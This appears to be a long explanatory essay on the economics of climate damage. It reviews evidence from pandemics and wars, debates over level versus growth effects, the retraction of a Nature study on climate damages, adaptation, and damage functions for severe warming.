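A pandemic kills workers but leaves buildings and land intact. Growth theory predicts that wages will then rise because labor is scarce, and that capital will earn less because there is more of it per worker, which is the opposite of what happens after bombing.

In *Longer-Run Economic Consequences of Pandemics* (2022), Òscar Jordà, Sanjay Singh and Alan Taylor studied pandemics since the fourteenth century that killed at least 100,000 people. GDP figures don't exist for most of that period, so they used European interest rates, adjusted for inflation. Rates fell for about twenty years after a pandemic, to roughly 1.5 percentage points below where they would otherwise have been, and took about forty years to return. After wars, rates tended to rise, as one would expect when people must replace lost capital. British wages, for which the records are sparser,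 rose by about 5% over the three decades after a pandemic.

The Black Death is the extreme case. It reached Europe in 1347 and killed perhaps a third to a half of the population. If 40% of people die and the land and buildings survive, the production formula implies that total output falls by 30% and output per survivor rises by 17%. The purchasing power of English laborers' wages rose by much more, roughly doubling over the next century, as repeated outbreaks kept the population falling and labor scarce. The rise was delayed because Parliament and the king tried to hold wages down and prices were high for a generation.

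An economy can be permanently smaller after a catastrophe while its survivors are richer. Modern pandemics may not make survivors richer. Covid-19 killed mostly old people, who had already stopped working, and heavy government borrowing during the pandemic pushed interest rates up.

### A shock that ends and a pressure that continues

Warming destroys some capital, such as factories wrecked by floods, and people can rebuild it. But much of the damage lowers productivity instead. In the production formula, a 10% fall in productivity lowers both output and the return on capital by 10%. The mechanism that helped Japan catch up then works in reverse. There is no shortage of capital to make up, and the lower return leads people to invest less, so output falls by about 14% in the long run.

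Repeated shocks leave a permanent loss even if the economy recovers fully from each one, as in Bilal and Känzig's model. Suppose a hot year lowers output by 1%, and the loss then shrinks steadily and is gone ten years later. If every year is that hot, output settles 5.5% below baseline, because each year's 1% loss adds to what remains of the losses from the previous nine. If each year is hotter than the last, the gap keeps widening. Evidence that countries recover after wars end therefore can't show that losses from continued warming will be temporary, since a war that never ended would also keep output down.

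Location is another weak point in the analogy. Davis and Weinstein concluded that Japanese cities grew back in the same places because their natural advantages, such as a harbor or a wide plain, survived the bombing. Warming, however, changes the geography. The theory that explains why people returned to Hiroshima also implies that they would not return to a coast that floods every year or to farmland that has lost its water. A country might still recover as a whole if its people moved to other regions, but a small island state has nowhere to move them.

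However, warming leaves the main sources of growth in place. Kenny argues that long-run growth rests on ideas, technologies and institutions, and on the people who make them. Japan and West Germany lost much of their capital in the war but kept their engineers, and they soon grew faster than ever. Warming does not erase technical knowledge, but it could slow the discovery of new ideas, which is part of the dispute over whether heat affects growth itself.

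People also have much more warning of damage from warming than from a war. The most destructive raids on Japan took place within five months, while the oceans rise over decades. Owners will replace most machines within twenty years and many buildings before 2100 anyway. If they know which areas will flood, they can put the replacements somewhere safer at little extra cost. Ports, irrigation systems and whole cities are much harder to move.

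In Hsiang and Jina's data, countries that have faced many cyclones suffer less harm from a storm of a given strength than countries that have faced few, probably because they have spent money on stronger buildings and other protection. But even after centuries of cyclones, the countries used to them still lose income when one hits.

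## Whether heat lowers output once or slows growth for good

A country that loses output in a hot year may return to its previous path the next year, or it may stay slightly poorer forever. Economists call the first a level effect and the second a growth effect. Much of the gap between small and large estimates of climate damage comes from which effect they assume. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Effects of Climate and Weather on Economic Output*, estimate that future losses from a growth effect would be more than twenty times those from a level effect.

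### How 1% becomes 2% or 53%

Suppose that a year 1°C hotter than normal lowers a country's output by 1%. With a level effect, output returns to its baseline as soon as the weather returns to normal. With a growth effect, the loss is permanent, because the country resumes its normal growth rate from a lower starting point. The effect could also fall between the two, with the loss lasting ten years, for example, and then disappearing.

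A single hot year does little harm in any of these cases, but warming makes every year hot. The table shows how far output is below the baseline after 75 years.

| Temperature | Level effect | Loss that lasts ten years | Growth effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year 1°C hotter, then back to normal | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Every year 1°C hotter | 1% | 10% | 53% |
| Steady warming that reaches 2°C | 2% | 17% | 53% |

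A growth effect leaves the country with 0.99⁷⁵, or 47%, of its baseline income after 75 years at 1°C of warming. Steady warming to 2°C over those 75 years does the same damage, because it also averages 1°C and a growth effect accumulates each year's losses. With a level effect, only the final temperature affects the final loss. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, people after 75 years of steady warming to 2°C would have 4.3 times today's income with a level effect and 2.1 times with a growth effect.

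Growth is one percentage point lower in the hot year in all three cases, which differ only in what happens afterward. After a level effect, growth is a point higher than normal the next year as output catches up, but there is no such rebound after a growth effect. Researchers therefore add up the changes in growth in the hot year and several years after it. A total near zero suggests a level effect.

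That total is hard to measure. If each year's figure has an independent margin of error of half a point, the ten-year total has a margin of about 1.6 points, which is larger than the effect the researcher is looking for. Investment makes the measurement harder still, because a country that earns less also invests less, and so even a pure level effect can slow growth for several years.

### Dell, Burke, Kahn and Nath

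Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken started much of this research with *Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth* (2012), a panel study covering half a century. In poor countries, a year 1°C hotter lowered growth by about 1.3 percentage points, while rich countries showed no clear effect. Dell, Jones and Olken thought heat might slow growth itself, perhaps by weakening the investment in institutions that makes an economy more productive. But Newell, Prest and Sexton point out in *The GDP-Temperature relationship* (2021) that the estimated effect changes sign in later years. They read this as a level effect, in which heat lowers output and growth then rebounds.

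Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel changed the shape of the relationship in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production* (2015). They let the harm from an extra degree depend on how hot a country already is. Their estimate of the effect on annual growth is roughly

0.0127 × T − 0.00049 × T²,

where T is the country's average temperature in degrees Celsius. This is an upside-down U that peaks near 13°C. An extra degree raises growth by about 0.8 points in a country that averages 5°C and lowers it by about 1.2 points in one that averages 25°C. On this account poor countries suffer more mainly because they are hot, and rich countries are not safe. Assuming that the effect on growth lasts, Burke and his co-authors projected that unmitigated warming would leave world income 23% below baseline in 2100.

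They also tested whether the effect lasts by including temperatures from up to five earlier years. According to Newell and colleagues, the total effect on growth could not be distinguished from zero in any of these tests. The 23% estimate therefore assumes a permanent effect that the data neither confirm nor rule out.

In *Long-term macroeconomic effects of climate change* (2021), Matthew Kahn and five co-authors assumed that people get used to a new climate over a few decades. They measured heat by how far a year's temperature departs from the average of the previous decades, so in their model a country suffers only while it is warming. They project a loss of about 7% of world income per person by 2100 if temperatures keep rising by 0.04°C a year, and about 1% if the rise slows to 0.01°C a year.

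Ishan Nath, Valerie Ramey and Peter Klenow place the effect between the two extremes in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (2024). They argue that heat cannot slow one country's growth forever, because countries copy each other's technology, which ties their growth rates together. But they also find that the damage from a hot year lasts for years, partly because the temperature takes time to fall back. Their projected losses are three to five times larger than those from a level effect, and a quarter to a half as large as those from a permanent growth effect.

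The argument about technology is probably the best reason to doubt a permanent growth effect. Taken literally, Burke's curve implies that a country averaging 25°C would grow about 7 percentage points a year more slowly than an otherwise identical one at 13°C. After a century, the cooler country's income would be about a thousand times the hotter one's. Burke and his co-authors compare each country only with itself, so they never make this comparison. But their projection for 2100 treats a lasting change in temperature as a lasting change in growth, and nothing in history looks like a 7-point gap caused by heat.

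### Eight hundred versions of the same model

Economic theory does not determine which of these formulas is right, so Newell and colleagues estimated 800 of them. The formulas differ in the shape of the temperature curve, in how they allow for each country's long-run trend, in how many earlier years they include, and in whether heat affects the level of output or its growth. Newell and colleagues compared them by cross-validation, fitting each formula to part of the data and checking how well it predicted the rest.

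Most of the versions that predicted best had level effects. Their 95% range for 2100 ran from a loss of 8.5% of GDP to a gain of 1.8%, with the middle at a loss of 1–2%. For those with growth effects, the range ran from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. Burke's preferred version was not among the versions that predicted best under any of the tests.

The range for growth effects looks lopsided, but it is equivalent to annual growth being roughly 2 percentage points lower or higher until 2100. That uncertainty is unremarkable in a single year but becomes enormous after eight decades of compounding. The range's width is a good reason not to base a forecast on growth models, though it isn't evidence that growth effects don't exist.

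The level models also performed less well than their narrow range suggests. The best formulas that included temperature predicted no better than formulas that left it out, and many had identical errors to four decimal places. Newell and colleagues found that heat lowers the level of output in poor countries, though only above 18°C and at a loose standard of significance, and they found no such effect in rich countries. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has long criticized this research, therefore goes too far when he writes that the 800 versions showed no significant effect of temperature on GDP (Pielke, in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*).

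### Inference and prediction

Burke's side replied on G-FEED (2020), a blog where he and other economists write about climate and food. They accepted that cross-validation works well for choosing a formula for prediction. But Burke's aim was causal inference, separating the effect of temperature from the effects of everything else that changes with it, and a formula can be good at one and bad at the other.

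Suppose a country warmed over several decades while its growth slowed because its workforce was aging. A formula without a separate trend for that country would attribute the slowdown to heat, and it would still predict well as long as the warming and the slowdown continued. Adding the trend would prevent this error but might make the predictions worse, because trends fitted to the past often fail in later years. Burke's preferred formula includes such trends, and every formula with them scored worse on two of Newell and colleagues' tests.

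The reply is right that predictive tests can't show which controls a study needs. A real effect can also be too small to improve predictions, since wars, oil prices and banking crises affect growth far more than the weather does. But Burke's paper became famous for a prediction about 2100, and a formula is a poor basis for such a prediction if it can't predict data held back from the same half-century it was fitted to.

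Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2026), in *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels*, go further and argue that prediction is a test of cause. One year's economy can't affect that year's weather, so a weather variable that keeps predicting growth in new data probably reflects a real effect of weather. They tested 708 predictors, built from 59 measures of climate, on up to 203 countries. Average temperature and its square had no predictive power. The most consistent predictor was the square of the previous year's highest humidity, which had received little attention, and even that predicted little.

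### The retracted *Nature* study

More data can help give a clearer answer. Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), divided countries into regions, about 20 per country on average, and added daily temperature swings and rainfall to the usual annual averages. In *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change*, published in *Nature* in April 2024, they estimated that warming would leave world income 19% below baseline by 2049, a loss of $38 trillion a year, whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. They projected a loss of 62% by 2100, about three times as large as earlier estimates of the same kind.

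Much of this came from how long the damage lasted. Kotz and his co-authors let a change in temperature affect growth for up to ten years, then added the yearly effects together, which places their study close to the middle column of the table above. Pielke notes that the estimated effect was as large seven years after the change as in the first year. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, argued that the effects should have faded and that a model with fewer years would have been better. Banks have an interest in lower estimates, because regulators use such estimates to test whether banks hold enough capital, but the point about adding up the yearly effects is fair.

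#### Uzbekistan

In August 2025, *Nature* published two critical comments. One, by Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, showed that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan, whose economy is a tiny share of the world's. Hsiang was one of Burke's co-authors in 2015 and does not himself think that warming does little economic damage.

The regional figures for Uzbekistan came from one source for 1995–1999 and another from 2000 on. The earlier figures were converted at market exchange rates instead of purchasing power parity, according to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025). Output therefore appeared to jump where the two series met. The statistical model treated the jump as real growth and matched it to the weather in those years.

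Removing the Uzbek data brought the estimates back in line with earlier studies. In *Too Big to Fail*, Pielke says this cut the loss for 2100 by about two-thirds, which would bring it from 62% down to a little over 20%. He also says the result was no longer statistically different from zero at any point in the century.

#### Twenty regions that behave like one or two

Christof Schötz, who works partly at PIK, raised a different problem. Dividing a country into 20 regions gives 20 times as many data points, but 20 times as much information only if the regions behave independently. A national banking crisis, for example, hits them all at once. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, measured how closely the regions moved together in the variation the model left unexplained. The average for regions of the same country was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that two regions move in perfect step.

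A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n regions have an average correlation of ρ, and their weather also moves together, they contain about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent regions. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, that is 1.5. Kotz and his co-authors had allowed for correlation between different years in the same region, which Schötz found to be close to zero, but not for correlation between regions in the same year. In the extreme case, their margins of error would be too small by a factor of about 3.7.

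When Schötz corrected for this, annual average temperature no longer had a significant effect, though it was the variable that mattered most for the projected losses. The original study found that losses under high and low emissions would clearly differ from 2049 on, but in the corrected version they were still indistinguishable in 2100. The correction also favored models with few lagged years, or with no climate variables at all.

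#### Revision and retraction

Kotz and his co-authors accepted most of the criticism. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth figures that spanned two data sources, added a control for changing trends, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The changes in their main results, shown below, come from the institute's questions and answers and PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025).

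| | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of world income by mid-century | 19% | 17% |
| Likely range | 11–29% | 6–31% |
| Yearly loss in money | $38 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Loss compared with the cost of limiting warming to 2°C | 6 times | 5 times |

The central estimate hardly moved, although removing Uzbekistan from the original model had sharply cut the estimated losses. The difference is due to the new controls, which make the model less sensitive to any single odd jump. The revised estimates without Uzbekistan fall within the main range. This is an improvement, but it also means that the choice of controls can affect the estimate as much as the error they were meant to guard against.

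Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision did not resolve his objection, because regions in the same economy are correlated however far apart they are. His own figures support this, since regions of the same country more than 1,000 km apart were as closely correlated (0.66) as regions nearer to each other (0.65). PIK (2025) replied that the correlations in its data decay with distance, and that the revised paper also shows the results with a 1,000 km limit and with whole countries as the unit.

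*Nature* retracted the study on December 3, 2025, with the agreement of all three researchers, who acknowledged in the retraction notice that the changes were "too substantial for a correction". In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took full responsibility for the original oversight and said they would submit a new version for peer review, though the institute gave no timetable. The manuscript *Author correction of "The economic commitment of climate change"* (August 2025) is public, and its online record now points to a newer version. As of early December 2026, no journal appears to have published a revised study.

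#### The central banks

By then the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of more than 130 central banks and financial supervisors, had built the estimates into the scenarios it released in November 2024. Banks and regulators use these scenarios to estimate how much lenders could lose to climate change. The new figures were more pessimistic than the ones they replaced. According to Pielke, the network warned users about the study's problems only after publishing the scenarios. In an article from AEI, an American think tank, critics asked why the network had relied on one study when results from the 800 models of Newell and colleagues ranged from large losses to large gains.

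EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, defended the study's approach and said its own projections, based on different data, were of the same order of magnitude. The Regulatory Review argued that one retraction does not undo economists' agreement that warming is costly. Both arguments have some merit, and the meta-analyses described earlier still show losses of several percent without Kotz's study. But estimates that share a method can share its errors, so a second panel study with a similar result is weaker support than it seems.

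A change of data source may have distorted other work too. Pielke (2026), in *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, reanalyzed two studies by Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin, who linked extreme heat to regional growth and assigned $28 trillion of losses to individual fossil fuel companies. In their data, output in 14 regions of Honduras rose by 76% to 395% in 2001, the year the source changed, while the national economy did not grow. Removing those 14 points, out of more than 20,000, lowers the total by a third. Pielke reports other errors, including one that made the losses too small, and says that correcting them all eliminates the $28 trillion. He is a committed critic and the reanalysis is his own, but he has published his data and code.

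### Curtin and Burgess: an unanswerable question

Finbar Curtin and Matthew Burgess, of the University of Wyoming, see a deeper problem than Kotz's errors, which were fixable. In *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* (2026), they argue that historical data cannot show how much a given amount of warming lowers GDP, no matter how good the data or the statistics are.

Most panel studies assume that the same curve describes how temperature affects the economy in every country and year. Curtin and Burgess give the counterexample of El Salvador and Iraq, which have about the same average temperature and similar incomes. When the two countries are estimated separately, hotter years go with higher output in El Salvador and lower output in Iraq. El Salvador is a tropical country with a large service sector, while Iraq is a desert oil state that has fought several wars. The relationship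 also changes over time. India, for example, had far more air conditioning and irrigation in 2015 than in 1965.

Researchers can't solve this problem by estimating a separate effect of heat for each country in each year, because the data contain only one observation for each. There would be as many unknown effects as observations. Researchers have to assume that some of the differences between countries or years don't exist, and the answer depends on which ones they rule out.

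Other work finds differences that are even harder to explain. *GDP and Temperature*, by Berg, Curtis and Mark, estimated how each country's growth responds to global temperature. When the planet warmed, growth eventually fell in all of the G7, a group of large rich economies, but rose in seven of the nine poorest countries. Dell and her co-authors found the reverse using local temperatures.

#### What happened to three well-known studies

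Curtin and Burgess then repeated three studies and changed their assumptions one at a time.

In Burke's study, removing six of more than 6,000 observations shrank the estimated effect of temperature on growth by about a quarter. All six were extreme economic booms or collapses unrelated to the weather that happened to fall in unusually hot or cold years. Rwanda's genocide came in a hot year, and Armenia's economy collapsed with the Soviet Union in a cold one. Curtin wrote in a summary that such events "implicitly predict how America will experience climate change". The effect also disappears when the data start after 2000.

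In Kahn's study, removing nine observations weakened the effect without eliminating it, and the results changed with the period studied. Damage in the model depends on whether warming speeds up, so the model projects gains for sub-Saharan Africa if the world cuts emissions quickly and warming slows. Those gains follow from the formula, and there is little reason to expect them in reality.

Curtin and Burgess found that the results from 1960 on in Bilal and Känzig's study of global temperature, which Bilal and Känzig used for their main projections, were sensitive to El Niño, the choice of years and controls for slow changes. In Bilal and Känzig's own checks, by contrast, adjusting for El Niño made little difference. The results from the longer record, back to 1860, held up better, but that record leaves out many of the countries most exposed to heat. Curtin and Burgess also doubt that 0.1°C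 of warming from El Niño affects rainfall and storms in the same way as 0.1°C from carbon dioxide.

#### Responses

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that the whole link from climate to GDP "does not seem to be working very well" (Marginal Revolution's *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship* (2026)). Some of his readers took this to mean that warming does little economic harm. The investor Garvin Jabusch replied in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that Curtin and Burgess's claim is about measurement, not harm. Jabusch runs a fund that invests in clean energy, but Curtin and Burgess reviewed his description of their paper, and they make the same point in their abstract. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile at any plausible level of damage.

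Pielke (2026), in *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics*, makes the opposite criticism, that they did not go far enough. He argues that because nobody experiences an annual average temperature or a GDP, there is no relationship between the two to measure. He compares trying to measure one to using baseball teams' payrolls and batting averages to learn whether a raise makes a player hit better. But his argument would also rule out studying how higher interest rates affect GDP, which economists can usefully do even though those rates act on individual firms and households.

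His complaint about annual averages is stronger. Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (November 2026), instead used daily temperatures in 1,659 regions and allowed for some seasons warming faster than others. This lowered projected growth at mid-century by a further 0.05 percentage points a year, adding about 16% to the damage.

Curtin and Burgess's argument is strongest against forecasts. An average can be informative even when countries differ, just as the average result of a drug trial is useful even though patients respond differently. But in a trial, doctors choose who gets the drug, and they then prescribe it to similar patients. A panel study gives the most weight to countries whose temperature varies most, and forecasts apply its result to a much hotter and richer world.

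Bad data can hide an effect of heat as well as create a false one. Removing six observations reduced Burke's estimated effect by a quarter. Schötz and colleagues checked the most extreme growth figures by hand and removed those that came from wars, political collapse or faulty records. They also removed figures that statisticians had filled in by assumption, and dropped 3,422 of 15,189 observations in all. In one model with a level effect, temperature narrowly missed statistical significance in the raw data. In the cleaned data, a pattern that strong would appear by chance about 1 time in 1,000 if temperature had no effect.

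### Do people adapt?

Whether heat lowers output once or slows growth for good depends partly on adaptation. A lasting rise in temperature slows growth only until people have fully adjusted to it, and keeps slowing growth if they can't. Most panel studies can't settle the question because they measure responses to a single hot year.

Dong and colleagues also tried to measure the response to lasting warming, using data for 1,666 regions in 196 countries between 1990 and 2015. Among regions that average 25°C, an extra degree from one year to the next lowered growth by 1.7 percentage points in poor regions and 1.5 points in rich ones. The pattern looked like a growth effect. If it persisted, 2°C of warming would cut income per person in 2100 by about 35%.

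Dong and colleagues then averaged the data over five or ten years and compared one period with the next, to separate lasting changes in climate from passing weather. On average the damage was no longer statistically significant. It was large only in the very hottest places, where an extra degree at 29°C lowered growth over a decade by 33 percentage points, a figure too big to take literally. They conclude that weather shocks overstate the effect of climate change. That may be true, but 25 years of data contain only a few such periods, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

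The same method gave a more pessimistic result for American farms. In *Adaptation to Climate Change* (2016), Marshall Burke and Kyle Emerick compared counties that had warmed by different amounts over two decades. They found that farmers had offset at most half of the harm that extreme heat does to corn in a single year, and more likely none.

Protecting people from heat has been easier than protecting crops. Alan Barreca and colleagues found in *Adapting to Climate Change* (2016) that deaths caused by a very hot day in the United States fell by about 75% over the twentieth century, almost entirely after 1960, when home air conditioning spread.

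That suggests that growing richer itself protects people. Pielke cites two studies in which a 1% rise in income per person cut death and damage rates from natural disasters by about half a percent. If that held over a long period, those rates would fall by about 30% in a country whose income per person doubled, and by about half in one whose income per person grew 2% a year for 75 years, to 4.4 times its starting level.

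The GDP studies disagree on whether higher income also protects output from heat. Dell's and Newell's results suggest that rich countries lose little from heat. Burke's 2015 study and Dong's find that heat harms rich and poor places at the same temperature about equally. Few rich countries are hot, so it is hard to tell which studies are right. Singapore and the Gulf states are exceptions, but their income from trade and oil makes it hard to infer from them how well a hotter India or Nigeria could cope.

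Researchers also disagree about whether the effect has changed over time. Burke and his co-authors found in 2015 that the relationship between temperature and growth had stayed the same since 1960, which suggests that half a century of growth and new technology had not helped economies withstand heat. Curtin and Burgess reanalyzed the same data and found that the effect disappears after 2000. Adaptation could explain that, but so could chance, because two decades contain few large temperature swings.

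## Whether incomes would still rise with 4°C of warming or more

Even if heat slows growth, a projected loss for 2100 is measured against what incomes would have been without further warming, and that baseline rises over time. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel project a 23% loss, but the average person in their projection is still much richer than today. Growth-based optimism is the view that people in the future will be much richer than people today, even after climate damage. This is less certain with severe warming than with 2°C or 3°C, because the losses may be far larger and there is much less evidence.

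### Halstead's case for continued growth

The researcher John Halstead defends this view in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022). He mainly wanted to know whether warming could end civilization, because longtermists think that influencing the very distant future is a key moral priority. He expects income per person to rise by several hundred percent by 2100 despite warming. The expert surveys he cites give increases of 200% to 2,000%, or 3 to 21 times today's income. His growth scenarios leave out the possibility that advanced AI speeds up growth.

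To estimate the damage, Halstead relies on sector studies, which add up separate harms such as floods, failed crops and lost working hours. Of the six he compares, one puts the cost of 4°C of warming at about 2% of world GDP in 2100, and the other five put it at 4–6%. He trusts a 2019 study by Jun'ya Takakura and colleagues most, because it covers nine kinds of harm and places a value on lives lost to heat, hunger and floods. If the economy grows 2% a year, a 5% loss means it reaches any given size about two and a half years later.

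Farming illustrates the argument. Warming lowers harvests below what they would otherwise be, but better seeds, fertilizer and irrigation have raised them by much more. Cereal yields have roughly tripled in 60 years, even though the planet has warmed by about 0.8°C since 1980. Halstead expects people to eat more on average than they do today, even with 4°C of warming. But yields of some crops have started to level off, and he cites a warning against assuming that the gains of the past 50 years will continue.

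### The loss that would cancel growth

If baseline income grows at a rate g for n years and warming takes away a fraction L, people end up with (1 + g)ⁿ × (1 − L) times today's income. They are no richer than today when this equals 1, so the break-even loss is

L = 1 − 1 / (1 + g)ⁿ.

| Baseline growth per year | Income after 75 years without warming, as a multiple of today's | Break-even loss after 75 years | Break-even loss after 55 years |
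|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 31% | 24% |
| 1% | 2.1 | 53% | 42% |
| 2% | 4.4 | 77% | 66% |
| 3% | 9.2 | 89% | 80% |

At 2% growth, the damage from 4°C of warming would have to be about 15 times what the sector studies estimate to leave people no better off than today. Even at 0.5% growth, it would have to be six times the estimate. So if these studies are roughly right, people would still be better off than today at either growth rate.

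The growth rate matters as much as the damage. Assuming 1% growth a year is not especially pessimistic, because income per person grows by an average of 0.88% a year until 2300 in the median projection used in GIVE.

Warming could also cause large losses even if incomes stay above today's level. If people would have become 4.4 times as rich as today without warming, but end up only slightly richer, they lose about three-quarters of the income they would have had.

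### Sector studies or statistics

Halstead gives several reasons for trusting sector studies over statistical ones, whose estimates of losses can reach 25% or more at 4°C. Studies of yearly weather leave out deaths, illness and slow changes such as sea-level rise. They also rely on poor temperature data for many countries, some of which have no weather station for hundreds of miles.

Halstead's main objection is to the size of Burke's estimates. Burke estimates that warming of 4–5°C would cost sub-Saharan Africa and much of southern Asia about 90% of GDP, while Takakura's study puts the loss in Africa and Asia at 5–15%. If Burke is right, Halstead argues, the sector studies must have missed an enormous harm that is nevertheless visible in the effects of past weather. He finds this implausible, especially since heat is supposed to do much of its damage by making workers less productive, which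 air conditioning can largely prevent.

A later statistical study by Harding, Moreno-Cruz, Quaas and others supports him. They allowed for convergence, the tendency of an economy that has fallen below its potential to grow faster until it catches up. If a formula leaves this out, a temporary loss can look permanent. With convergence included, they estimate that unmitigated warming would cost 6% of world output, close to the estimates from the sector studies.

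But the sector studies are less independent than their similar results suggest. Five of the six rely on research from before the IPCC's 2013–2014 report. None includes tipping points or conflict, and only two count harms that have no market price. Halstead himself thinks they very probably understate the damage. One harm they may be missing is the extreme weather that Bilal and Känzig link to global temperature.

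Losses could also be large in cool, rich countries that many models treat as safe. LSE's *Climate change could cause damages equivalent to up to 20% of GDP* reports a study in which 4°C of warming causes damage worth up to a fifth of GDP in the United Kingdom. That is far above the sector studies' figure for the world, but well below the break-even loss at 1% growth.

Halstead's argument is a good reason to doubt a 90% loss but a weaker reason to believe in a 5% loss, because adding up known harms can't show how much unknown harms would add.

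### Why past weather says little about 4°C

Between 1950 and 2010, the planet's average temperature never changed by more than about 0.3°C from one year to the next. Warming of 4°C would mean a lasting increase of more than 2.5°C from today's temperature.

Suppose one economist thinks T degrees of extra warming would reduce output by 2 × T percent, and another thinks the loss would be 2 × T + 0.5 × T³ percent. At 0.3°C, both formulas give a loss of about 0.6%, and they differ by about a hundredth of a percentage point. At 3°C, the first gives 6% and the second 19.5%. Economists can't use past GDP records to determine which formula is right, because ordinary recessions are hundreds of times larger than the difference between the formulas at the small temperature changes in those records.

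Weather varies more in individual countries than in the global average, but with 4°C of warming or more, countries that are already among the hottest would enter a climate that no economy has experienced. Estimates of economic losses based on past weather omit a century of rising seas, which would increase losses, and decades of adaptation, which would reduce them, so it is unknown whether the estimates are too low or too high overall.

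### A 40% loss when the rest of the world is hot too

Neal, Newell and Pitman (2025), in *Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming*, added global average temperature and rainfall to three well-known statistical formulas. They reasoned that trade protects a country from bad weather at home, because if its harvest fails, it can buy food from somewhere that had a good year. But when the whole planet is hot, more countries have bad years at once, and imports become scarce and expensive.

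They used data for 169 countries from 1962 to 2022 and ran 2,500 forecasts for each formula, drawing on 22 climate models. The table shows the median losses for each formula in 2100 under SSP5-8.5, a scenario with about 4.4°C of warming, compared with a low-emissions future.

| Formula based on | Country's own weather only | With world weather added |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 4% | 19% |
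| Kotz and colleagues | 11% | 40% |
| Burke and colleagues | 28% | 86% |

In the main result, averaged across economic and climate models, the loss rises from about 11% to about 40%. The retraction of Kotz's study does not directly undermine the middle row, because Neal and colleagues used national data, which did not include the faulty regional figures for Uzbekistan. When they fitted a new damage function to their results and put it into DICE-2023, the best amount of warming fell from about 2.7°C to 1.7°C.

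Estimated income losses range from 19% to 86% depending on the formula. In Kahn's, people eventually adapt to any climate, while in Burke's, each hot year can slow growth permanently. The data don't settle which is right. If incomes would otherwise grow 2% a year, people would end up with 3.6 times today's income under Kahn's formula and less than today's under Burke's.

As with Bilal and Känzig's estimates, a few warm years that happened to coincide with recessions could distort the result. Neal and colleagues found that it still holds after adjusting for El Niño and carbon dioxide, but unlike Bilal and Känzig, they do not adjust for oil prices or world recessions in their main equations.

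The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the historical data, in which the average temperature across countries has a mean of 18.4°C and a standard deviation of 0.43°C. Under SSP5-8.5, that average reaches 24.6°C in 2100, 14 standard deviations above the historical mean. Neal and colleagues admit that the straight-line relationship they extend that far is "almost certainly untrue". The 40% figure is therefore more useful as evidence that ignoring the rest of the world biases estimates downward than as a forecast for 4°C.

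### Weitzman's steeper curve

Weitzman's dismal theorem concerned the chance of extreme outcomes. In *GHG Targets as Insurance against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), he proposed a damage function that could be used in ordinary models. It leaves this share of output after damage:

1 / [1 + (T / 20.46)² + (T / 6.081)^6.754].

The first term in T is similar to the one in Nordhaus's older models. The second is tiny at low temperatures but grows extremely fast from about 4°C.

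| Warming | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss in Weitzman's function |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 3% | 3% |
| 4°C | 5.5% | 9% |
| 5°C | 9% | 25% |
| 6°C | 12.5% | 50% |

Weitzman chose the 50% loss as a plausible guess, not from measurements. He chose a 99% loss at 12°C because research on heat stress suggested that, with that much warming, much of the land where people now live would become too hot and humid to survive outdoors. He then found exponents that made the curve pass through both points. He wanted to show that an economist could accept Nordhaus's estimates for moderate warming and still expect ruin at high temperatures.

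Surveys of experts do not settle the matter. According to Halstead, economists surveyed by Howard and Sylvan in 2021 expected losses of 10–16% at 5°C and 20–25% at 7°C, far smaller than on Weitzman's curve. In Nordhaus's much smaller 1994 survey, individual answers for 6°C ranged from 1% to 62%, and natural scientists expected far more damage than economists did.

Howard and Sylvan's respondents also gave a 5% chance that warming would be costing 18% of world output by 2025. Halstead takes this as a sign that their judgments were poorly calibrated.

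Under Weitzman's damage function, economic growth would still outweigh the losses from 4°C of warming. Even with 6°C, people would be slightly richer than today if incomes would otherwise have grown by 1% a year for 75 years. With 7°C, the loss reaches 73%, which would leave people much poorer than today at the same growth rate.

### Damage that slows or stops growth

Because warming can't slow technical progress in DICE, income keeps rising in almost any scenario. Two papers from 2015 changed that assumption.

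Frances Moore and Delavane Diaz, in *Temperature impacts on economic growth warrant stringent mitigation policy*, divided the world in the DICE model into a rich and a poor region. Using estimates by Dell, Jones and Olken, they let heat either slow productivity growth or wear out capital faster. Without cuts in emissions, growth in the poor region falls from about 3.2% to 2.6% a year, which leaves income there about 40% below baseline by 2100. Even so, 85 years of growth at 2.6% would multiply income almost ninefold.

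Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern got more severe results in *Endogenous Growth, Convexity of Damage and Climate Risk*. In one version of their model, warming destroys some machines and buildings. In an ordinary growth model, this would reduce output but not stop growth. Dietz and Stern assumed that investment also spreads new knowledge, because firms learn by installing and using new equipment, so the loss of capital also slows progress. In another version, some of the damage lowers productivity directly.

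Dietz and Stern combined these changes with Weitzman's damage function and with a steeper one in which half of output is lost at 4°C. Under their most severe assumptions, consumption per person eventually stops growing and falls. Standard models therefore show endless growth partly because their builders assumed it. But the decline in Dietz and Stern's model also follows from an assumption, since they did not derive the 50% loss at 4°C from data.

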